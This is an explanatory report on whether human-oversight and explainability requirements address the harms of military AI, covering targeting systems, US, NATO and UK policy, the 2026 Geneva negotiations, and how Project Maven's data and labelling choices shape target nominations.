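# Whether human oversight and explainability requirements address the harms of military AI

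## What counts as military AI, and what do oversight and explainability mean?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to draw predictions, recommendations or decisions from data. Some of these programs forecast when an aircraft engine will need repair. Others search drone footage for vehicles, rank people as possible targets or steer a missile through its last seconds of flight. The Pentagon alone is building more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a radio station's account of a review by the US Congress's audit agency. The auditors surveyed ten officials who work on such weapons and tools, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

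Rules and policies for these systems often ask for a person to oversee the use of force and for outputs that people can explain or trace. What these safeguards can achieve depends on the system, because a missile that picks its own target and a program that puts a name on a list go wrong in different ways. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates should drop the word "AI" wherever possible and name the particular system, because a criticism of one type often does not carry over to another.

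### Weapons that engage, software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, is a standard example. It detects and destroys enemy radar emitters. The people who launch it decide where to send it, but nobody chooses which radar it attacks. Such a weapon need not contain AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some classifications include landmines.

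A decision support system is software that analyses data to help a person decide. It may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action. One such recommendation is a target nomination, the proposal of a person, object or place as a possible target before legal review and approval. Israel's Lavender system reportedly nominates people. Wood and colleagues, relying mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, write that Lavender combines phone-call patterns, messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, evaluates buildings and infrastructure. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve the resulting strike.

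The two kinds of system differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that precautions for weapons must focus on limits set before launch and the means to intervene afterwards, while precautions for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

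The same system can be decision support or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it alone. If operators passively approve every recommendation, a system officially described as decision support also works in effect as an autonomous weapon.

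### Rules, learned patterns and language models

Military software also differs in how it arrives at its output. Rule-based software follows steps that a programmer wrote. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed. The same input always yields the same output, and anyone with the formula can check the result by hand. Armed forces have used such tools for decades.

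In machine learning, developers train a model on examples instead of writing the decisive rule themselves. In the most common method, people label each example with the category the model should reproduce, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Labelling can take a lot of human work. Thousands of people initially labelled and sorted data for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to find objects in drone footage.

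The software in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile was trained this way on more than 800,000 image frames, and in an emergency it can lock on to fixed targets without the operator. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film or computer video, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon that kills. The comparison is rough, since well-chosen stills hold more variety than continuous film. But the missile's reliability depends on which vehicles, weather and terrain the frames show, and we can't learn that from the number of frames.

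Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to requests. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, that helps users choose a munition for a given target. The fluency of the chatbot's advice is not evidence that the advice is correct.

A single product can combine all of these techniques. The software company Palantir says its MetaConstellation platform uses image-recognition models to track objects, language processing to search text, and user-written rules to trigger alerts. Calling the whole product "explainable" would therefore mean little without saying which part the explanation covers.

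### From objective to damage assessment

Armed forces plan and carry out strikes through a targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. The table divides these phases into the decisions people make.

| Step | What people do | Where AI can enter |
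|---|---|---|
| Objective | Commanders settle what the operation should achieve | Wargames and simulations, so far more an aspiration than a practice |
| Nomination | Analysts propose a person, object or place | Pattern-finding in images, phone records and intercepts; ranked lists |
| Verification | Analysts check that the target is what the nomination claims | Object recognition; combination of data from several sensors |
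| Legal review | Commanders and legal advisers test the plan against the law | Software that assesses lawfulness or estimates civilian harm |
| Choice of weapon | Planners match munition and timing to the target | Models of weapon effects; language-model assistants |
| Approval | A commander authorises, changes or refuses the strike | Displays that filter and order what the commander sees |
| Strike | A crew attacks, or releases a weapon that will | Tracking and guidance; selection and engagement by an autonomous weapon |
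| Damage assessment | Analysts establish what the strike hit and whom it harmed | Comparison of images from before and after |

Autonomous weapons are used only in the strike itself, while decision support can be used at every step. The steps can repeat, happen in reverse order or happen at the same time, and if a target moves, people may have to return to verification minutes before an attack. One Israeli tool, known as "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert its operators when a person already on a target list reaches a given place.

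Much of the judgement in targeting comes before a commander approves a strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work, so the commander chooses among options that other people and, increasingly, their software have already shaped. They describe the Maven Smart System, the interface that grew out of Project Maven, as a map on which yellow boxes can mark potential targets and blue boxes can mark no-strike zones. An American official told Bloomberg that US forces relied on Maven in carrying out more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The official stressed that Maven was used to find possible targets, and that people double-checked its recommendations and made the decisions to strike. Human approval of this kind does not establish that the map was accurate. If a clinic is missing from the no-strike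 data, no blue box appears around it, and the officer sees it as an ordinary building.

### Three rules of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs the use of military systems whether or not they contain AI. *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out the three rules that matter most here. They are treaty rules under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and also customary law in both international and civil wars.

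Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A building becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time.

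Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no numerical limit. Lawfulness depends on the attacker's forecasts of harm and advantage, so the number of civilians actually killed, even if it is zero, does not determine whether a strike was lawful.

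Precautions are duties of care that require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, to refrain from attacking when the expected harm looks excessive, and to give affected civilians effective warning unless circumstances prevent it.

People remain responsible for these judgements, but the type of system changes when and how they make them. The user of an autonomous weapon makes them before activation, and the facts may have changed by the time the weapon finds a target. The user of a decision-support system makes them closer to the attack, but from information that software has selected. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilistic advice weakens the case-by-case care expected under the law.

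### What counts as oversight

An oversight requirement is any rule that a person must judge, approve, supervise or be able to stop what a system does. The usual terms describe the person's position relative to a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is active.

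The Pentagon uses different terms in its directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which a White House memorandum has since ordered it to review. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A weapon that selects targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

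These labels describe the operator's role, which armed forces can change without changing the machine. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, which would put the operator in the loop.

A person in the loop may still contribute little, as Nadibaidze and colleagues stress. People may lack time or information, or may accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, a tendency known as automation bias. These concerns underlie the demand for meaningful human control, which means that human involvement in the use of force should be substantive and not merely formal. States and scholars disagree about what this requires, but one widely shared minimum is that people can reasonably foresee and control a weapon's behavior and effects. The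 United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which its diplomats at the United Nations described in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting.

### Interpretable, explainable, traceable

Interpretability is how well a person can follow a model's workings directly, as they might follow a formula for an aircraft's range. Explainability is how well people can obtain understandable and accurate reasons for a system's output. When a model is too complex to follow, a separate method can generate an explanation, but that explanation may be wrong. Many machine-learning systems are "black boxes", meaning that even specialists struggle to work out how they produced an output from a given input.

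Traceability means keeping records from which investigators can later reconstruct data, versions, outputs and human decisions. It matters because many people shape a system over its life cycle, which runs from problem framing through data, training, testing, use and review to retirement. Good records can show who chose the training data and who approved the strike, but they cannot by themselves show why the model gave one building a high score.

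A hypothetical case shows how a system can have some of these properties without the others. An army uses software to find rocket stores in a city, and one night the software flags a warehouse as a target. The building is actually a bakery, where lorries come and go before dawn and the ovens warm the roof.

Suppose first that a neural network, a learned model with millions of adjustable numbers, made the nomination and gave it a score of 0.91. The army stores every image, the model version, the score and the time the officer pressed "approve", so the nomination is traceable. It is not interpretable, because nobody can follow the network's arithmetic, or explainable, because the screen shows no reasons. The officer is in the loop, since no strike can go ahead without her. But she has forty nominations to clear in an hour, or ninety seconds each, and she sees only a score and one photograph,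 so few people would say she has meaningful control.

Now suppose a simple points rule made the nomination. A building earns one point if more than five lorries arrive between midnight and four, one if its roof is warmer than its neighbours' and one if a known launch site lies within two kilometres. Three points produce a nomination. The officer can work through the rule herself, and the screen lists the three grounds accurately, so the system is both interpretable and explainable. However, the army overwrites its sensor data every morning and has no record of who chose the thresholds, so investigators can reconstruct very little after the strike. An officer who knows the district might realise that the building is a bakery, but one who doesn't would have three accurate grounds for wrongly concluding that it is a military target.

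### The kinds of harm at issue

A strike on a bakery is the most familiar sort of harm in debates on military AI, but there are others, and one operation can cause several of them:

- Mistaken strikes: an attack hits a person or object that was not a lawful target.
- Excessive civilian harm in lawful-looking strikes: the target is genuine, but the expected cost to civilians outweighs the military gain.
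- Unaccountable harm: because of how a system acted, nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the result.
- Harms from scale and speed: more attacks follow one another faster, with less time to discover that civilians are present.
- Harms from surveillance: armed forces gather the calls, faces and movements of whole populations to feed their systems.
- Harms to the people who make the data: the work of labelling and sorting material injures, distresses or exploits those who do it.
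- Harms to international stability: fast or unpredictable systems turn a crisis into a war, or widen a war, before leaders can intervene.

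## What do current rules require?

No treaty yet specifically regulates autonomous weapons or software that recommends targets. Beyond humanitarian law, governments and alliances have written directives and principles, and in September 2026 the states party to a weapons convention agreed on non-binding elements for possible rules on autonomous weapons. Nearly all of these texts call for human judgement in some form. Fewer call for explanations, and negotiators removed that provision from the September text in the last two days of talks.

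### The Pentagon's directive, principles and strategy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. An officer can exercise judgment by sending a weapon to search a specific stretch of sea for two hours for one class of ship, and the weapon can then attack without further approval.

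The directive allows weapons that select their own targets, but senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised defences that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The interface must be readily understandable to operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It can meet these requirements without showing why the software classed a lorry as a missile launcher.

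The five AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 cover more than the directive because they apply to all the Pentagon's AI, in combat and outside it. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. "Traceable" comes closest to an explainability requirement. It means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that auditors should be able to examine its methods, data sources and documentation. A team could satisfy this with excellent records even if nobody could explain the model's individual outputs.

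In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls its plan an AI acceleration strategy. Hegseth told the department to become "AI-first" and ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. He treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfect systems. The memorandum does not change the law, but it adds pressure on the people who apply the department's other policies. Even before it was issued, according to congressional auditors cited by KJZZ, teams did not always follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI.

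American officers must obey the directive as they obey other departmental orders. But the department can waive or rewrite it, and the White House review may lead to changes.

### NATO and British policy

NATO's allies agreed on six principles in their 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles are a political commitment that each ally carries out through its own policy. The Pentagon lists only traceability, while NATO also lists explainability but defines it modestly. Applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent" through review methods, sources and procedures, which an engineer or auditor would use long before or after a strike. This wording does not require that an officer with ninety seconds per target nomination be given an explanation.

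The British Ministry of Defence published its AI principles in 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means to do so. Human responsibility must be clear, and the ways people exercise control must be defined throughout a system's life cycle. The ministry also rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

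The policy containing that phrase allows control through limits set beforehand, so a person need not pick each target. It gives the example of a warship that may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than its crew could react. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate told other states in September 2026 that human mechanisms were "only one facet" of the controls needed to comply with the law. She added that human judgement was still critical. On this view, armed forces may have people choose the limits within which a machine picks targets, rather than the targets themselves, and still comply with British policy if the context justifies it.

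### The Geneva drafts

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met for thirty days to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a running draft after each round. In September 2025, 39 parties and three observer states called for negotiations based on this draft. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*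 (2025) lists France, Germany and Pakistan among those parties, but does not list the United States, Russia, China or Britain.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for lawful use and recommended that states ensure it "across the lifecycle". Under the draft, states would limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements, and would make sure that people could deactivate the weapon in time. The recommended measures also included tests in realistic simulations, training for operators, and steps to counter biased data and automation bias.

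The December draft did not mention explainability, predictability, reliability or traceability. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports complaints in January that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in March that nobody could adequately understand the effects of a weapon that lacked such qualities.

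Paragraph 39(c) of the draft final report that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the weapon's "operation and functioning", according to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In a statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the paragraph.

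The states adopted their final report on the night of 4 to 5 September. Its official date is the 4th because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch published a list of what had been cut from the final version. The table shows this list beside the two earlier drafts.

| Subject | 18 December 2025 | 7 July 2026 | Adopted 4–5 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", including across the life cycle | Human judgement and control, with four specific measures | "Control and human judgment" |
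| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned | All four required | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | Life-cycle requirements, including testing | References to design and development removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | A person must be able to assess them | Reference removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, on Human Rights Watch's reading |

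The chair described the text slightly more favorably when he presented the report the following week. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, he spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a broader term than humanitarian law. He also listed measures to reduce risk "at various stages of the life cycle". The two accounts could both be accurate if the final text still recommends steps such as testing but no longer addresses the designer or developer by name. The text would then do less to constrain the choices people make before a weapon exists, such as what data to collect and which labels to use.

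### How explainability dropped out

Some states defended the four terms until the end. On 2 September Mexico welcomed "predictability, explainability and traceability", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Australia's delegate recognised that the terms mattered to many states but said they had "separate technical meanings", which made them hard to combine in one clause.

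The next morning the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said some delegations did not see this paragraph's terminology as agreed under humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning. He kept it because it mattered to many others, and added clarifications. He also changed a duty to ensure understanding to a duty to ensure that understanding was possible, since nobody can guarantee what another person will understand. Switzerland called the revision a minimum and warned that further deletions could cause the whole package to fail, but the four terms had been removed by the following night.

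Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, but does not say which state objected to which word. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility, including on how people exercise judgement.

The legal argument behind the deletion has some force. The ICRC held that the clause merely put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. This is persuasive for predictability and reliability, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't direct it at a military objective. It is less persuasive for explainability. If a commander confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea and tests show that it attacks only warships, she can limit its effects without knowing how it distinguishes a warship from a ferry. States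 that want an explainability requirement therefore need a further reason, such as that explanations help investigators or expose errors that tests missed.

The chair says the adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. So people must be able to understand what the weapon will do, but the text no longer requires an explanation of how it does it. Dropping the traceability requirement may matter more for accountability, since investigators need records even when a weapon behaved as its makers predicted.

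### Control of the weapon or control of its effects

Delegations at the United Nations argued at length over changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the transcript of the debate, Israel's delegate says the older phrase could lead people to think it meant ongoing human control over a running system. Israel holds that people can exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Greece accepted the new word order because the text made clear that humans exercised the control.

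Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, using air defence as its example. If missiles arrive within seconds, no operator can think and intervene in a meaningful way, so a duty of constant control would rule out the weapons that most need autonomy.

The ICRC's delegate conceded that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. They can do that by limiting where the weapon operates, for how long and against what. Control then depends almost entirely on these limits, so the ICRC insisted that all of them must apply. Canada disagreed and regarded them as dependent on context, not as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that wording such as "can limit" would turn "essential safeguards into options".

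Philosophers also dispute whether limits set in advance can preserve human judgement. In the drafting, though, Israel, Singapore and the ICRC all rejected the idea that the law always requires an operator to watch and approve, and the resulting text does not require one. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance with such a requirement. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

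A few hours before the United Nations meeting adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that its references to control and human judgement created no standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Türkiye understood the word "must" in the text to mean only what each state was already obliged to do. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that spells out distinction, proportionality and precautions. The delegate also said that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. A state that keeps both secret can still keep internal records, but foreign investigators could not reconstruct much from them.

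### The November mandate

The September report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, which had to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the proposal failed to win consensus.

Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed on a two-year mandate. A group of governmental experts is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused the word "negotiate". The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi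 Nakamitsu, insisted that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The mandate goes further than the previous one because the experts must now work towards an instrument rather than just a list of elements. It creates no new duties for armies before 2028 and does not guarantee any after that.

Support for binding rules is broad, but the published counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that wanted to move to negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the CCW, a majority of its parties. The News' *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules at the November conference. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The assembly decides by vote, but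 its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. The CCW decides by consensus, so even 127 supporters would not be enough there.

### Why states disagree about binding rules

Both camps accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether its general rules are detailed enough for states to know what they may build and use.

Russia told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions or prohibitions. It claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that concerns humanitarian law. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods. The United States also prefers national guidelines and regards existing law as sufficient. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records that in 2025 it objected to "context-appropriate human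 judgement and control", arguing that the phrase was new and that existing law did not require it. The case for this position is that the law already forbids every indiscriminate attack, whatever the means, and that rules written for current machines may forbid more precise weapons developed later.

Austria replied at the preparatory meeting that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Türkiye's statement supports this worry, because Türkiye accepted a text while recording that the same "must" obliges different states to do different things. Panama said that people need to have control so that courts can determine who is liable if a weapon does what would be a war crime. Others see a gap in the law itself because it places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. bdnews24 (2026) attributes this argument to the chair.

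The ICRC makes the most specific case for going beyond existing law. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon could reliably spare civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wants to restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is very likely to be a lawful target whenever the weapon finds it, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon. Existing law forbids attacking the bus once it is back in civilian use, but doesn't require planners to avoid using autonomous weapons against buses altogether.

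The July draft contained neither restriction. The drafters had removed the limit to objects that are military by nature, which was in an earlier version. Both restrictions could be checked against a weapon's list of targets, unlike "appropriate" judgement, and neither depends on an operator's alertness or on an explanation from the software.

### Which texts reach decision support?

The Geneva texts cover only autonomous weapons. Before the adoption, the chair read out to the United Nations meeting how the group understood its final definition. Under that understanding, the definition applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It excludes a weapon if the people planning the attack have determined the targets themselves and includes it if they name only a category of target, which is roughly the distinction the Pentagon's directive makes.

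A strike that begins with software can easily fall outside the Geneva text. Suppose a program nominates a house, an officer approves it and a crew bombs it. The text does not apply because a person selected the target, although the key judgement may have come from the software. One delegation told the United Nations meeting that the essential question was "who determines the target". Critics of such systems doubt that an officer who accepts a suggestion within seconds has determined the target, and the chair's explanation does not settle the question.

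Directive 3000.09 is slightly broader, because its semi-autonomous category includes weapons whose own software finds possible targets, points them out and ranks them for an operator. But the directive covers only weapons, so its reviews do not apply to a separate program that produces target lists for a headquarters.

The Pentagon's 2020 principles, NATO's principles and the British policy cover military AI in general, including decision support. They are also the most loosely worded of the texts, using words like "appropriate" where the Geneva drafts listed limits on time, area and type of target. Explicit requirements for understanding and traceability therefore remain mainly in policies that governments can change on their own.

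This division partly reflects how diplomats have organised the subject. Autonomous weapons have had their own forum for more than a decade, while wider military AI has been discussed in the General Assembly, the Security Council and a series of summits on responsible military AI known as REAIM. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states may be missing a chance to align the two discussions. In September 2025, an expert commission that advised the REAIM summits made a non-binding recommendation that humans be responsible for all military AI throughout its life cycle, from design and testing to use, according to CIGI. For a program that only recommends targets, the binding rules are still those of humanitarian law, which requires the people who plan and decide on an attack to verify the target, whether or not the software gives them the information to do so.

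## Which human choices shape a system before anyone approves a target?

An officer who reviews a target nomination works with categories, scores and images that other people chose, sometimes years earlier. Any of those choices can contain an error that she cannot see on her screen. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme to find objects in drone footage, shows who makes these choices. The public record has gaps because the project's budget is secret and journalists have been unable to get its documents through freedom-of-information law. Much of what outsiders know comes from a book by the reporter Katrina Manson, who conducted hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026) praises the book's neutrality in the review *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, but notes that readers may wonder whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

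### Framing the problem

Senior officials decided what Project Maven should find and what would count as success. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who went on to run the project, wanted AI to process drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. According to Kraus, this impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. On 26 April 2017 Work signed the founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The objective was to turn the department's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed", beginning with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS).

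The armed forces had more video than they could watch. In OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), Shanahan, the project's director, describes this as one of the first problems his team took up. Allen (2017) writes that analysts counted cars and people on screens and typed the totals into spreadsheets, and that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's data. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where no lives were at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous.

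Cukor measured Project Maven's success by output, hoping that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's 2017 report *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He added that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". Google, an early contractor, told Fortune (2018) that its technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". However, Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects.

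If Manson is right, the team chose its first task because mistakes in it would do little harm, though it intended the technology for work in which mistakes can kill. Miscounting cars puts a wrong number in a spreadsheet, but the same mistake can lead to an attack if someone uses the detections to propose targets. An officer who sees a box around a vehicle can't tell whether the developers chose the acceptable error rate for counting vehicles or for attacking them.

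Speed has remained a measure of success. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and language models had since raised it to five thousand. These figures don't measure how many of those targets would be the right ones.

### Collecting the data

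The programme's staff and developers then decide which examples the model will learn from. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, cites a press report that Maven's developers used thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. The test site looked different from the footage, so they had to do further rounds of work on the software. Allen notes that footage can vary in the drone's altitude, the angle of view, the resolution and how crowded the scene is. Years later, the training data reportedly still overrepresented deserts, and the software's success rate fell in other environments.

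Some events are too rare to supply many training examples. Eric Schmidt, who then chaired a board advising the Pentagon on innovation, said in 2017 that AI was much easier to apply to traffic than to terrorism, because traffic occurs every day. Training data can also leave out conditions the system will meet in use, because nobody thought to record them. Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that when developers tried to put Maven's algorithms on small unmanned boats to recognise Chinese ships, spray on the lens sometimes interrupted the tracking.

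Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives the example of software that labels a child playing with a stick as an adult carrying a gun, and asks how many children with sticks were in the training data. There may have been none, in which case the officer would see the label and perhaps a high score, but no sign that the model had been trained without such examples.

### Choosing the categories

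Someone must also decide which categories the model should recognise. Maven began with 38 classes of object. The Pentagon has not published the list, but Suchman found a reference to an "ISIS pickup truck" in press coverage. A camera can show a pickup truck, but the claim that ISIS is using it has to come from other intelligence or from a guess.

Categories for people can depend even more on guesses. Suchman quotes a presentation by a technologist at the arms company Northrop Grumman, who wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Analysts then have to decide which actions mark an enemy. Just Security gives examples of how this goes wrong. Software might treat people digging beside a road at night as insurgents planting a bomb, but in hot countries road crews often work at night because it is cooler. In Gaza, frequent changes of phone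 number reportedly counted as one sign of a combatant, but civilians often change numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the fighting. Software might also mistake farmers who carry guns to protect livestock for combatants.

Written rules can contain the same kind of error. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that uses a red cursor to mark every object approaching at more than 300 knots as a possible threat. Airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military bases, so they would get the same red cursor as a missile, and an operator who doesn't know the rule wouldn't know to discount it.

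### Labelling the footage

Allen reports that people had to label more than 150,000 images one by one for Maven's first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Cukor called preparing the data "inherently governmental" work. He said that a large group of analysts and engineers was cleaning it, and that a data-labelling company provided services on the Pentagon's unclassified and classified networks so the department's own workforce could label it.

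People far outside the Pentagon did some of the labelling. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. Its platform divided work into small tasks for people around the world, who identified buildings, trees and other objects in the images. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed that these workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and said that most customers stayed anonymous. One former worker recalled that workers were usually told the reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it, but not which company would receive the data.

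Websites of this kind paid as little as $1 an hour, according to The Intercept, which does not give the rate for the Maven tasks. The platforms generally treated workers as contractors, with no right to a minimum wage, overtime or benefits. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, but this does not show where Maven's labellers lived. The executive said he knew of no ethical concerns among workers after the project became public. This is weak evidence of consent, because workers who never learned of their part in the project had no reason to complain. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have the right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial.

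Secrecy can also make the labels worse. A worker who thinks she is helping to train a driverless car may not care whether a long object on someone's shoulder is a pipe or a rocket launcher, since the car must avoid the person either way. Even people who know the purpose get tired. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* notes that labelling and sorting imagery is tedious and can lead to burnout and errors. If tired workers repeatedly labelled ambulances as vans, the model would learn to do the same, and the officer would see only the word "van".

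The Intercept's evidence dates from 2017 and 2018, so it does not show how military labellers work today. The labelling business has since grown. Manson suggests that Scale AI, a labelling company in which Meta has taken a 49 per cent stake, owes its rise partly to Cukor.

### Training the model and setting a threshold

During training, developers decide how heavily to penalise a missed target compared with a false alarm. The finished model typically gives each object or person a score, and someone has to choose how high that score must be for the system to nominate them as a target.

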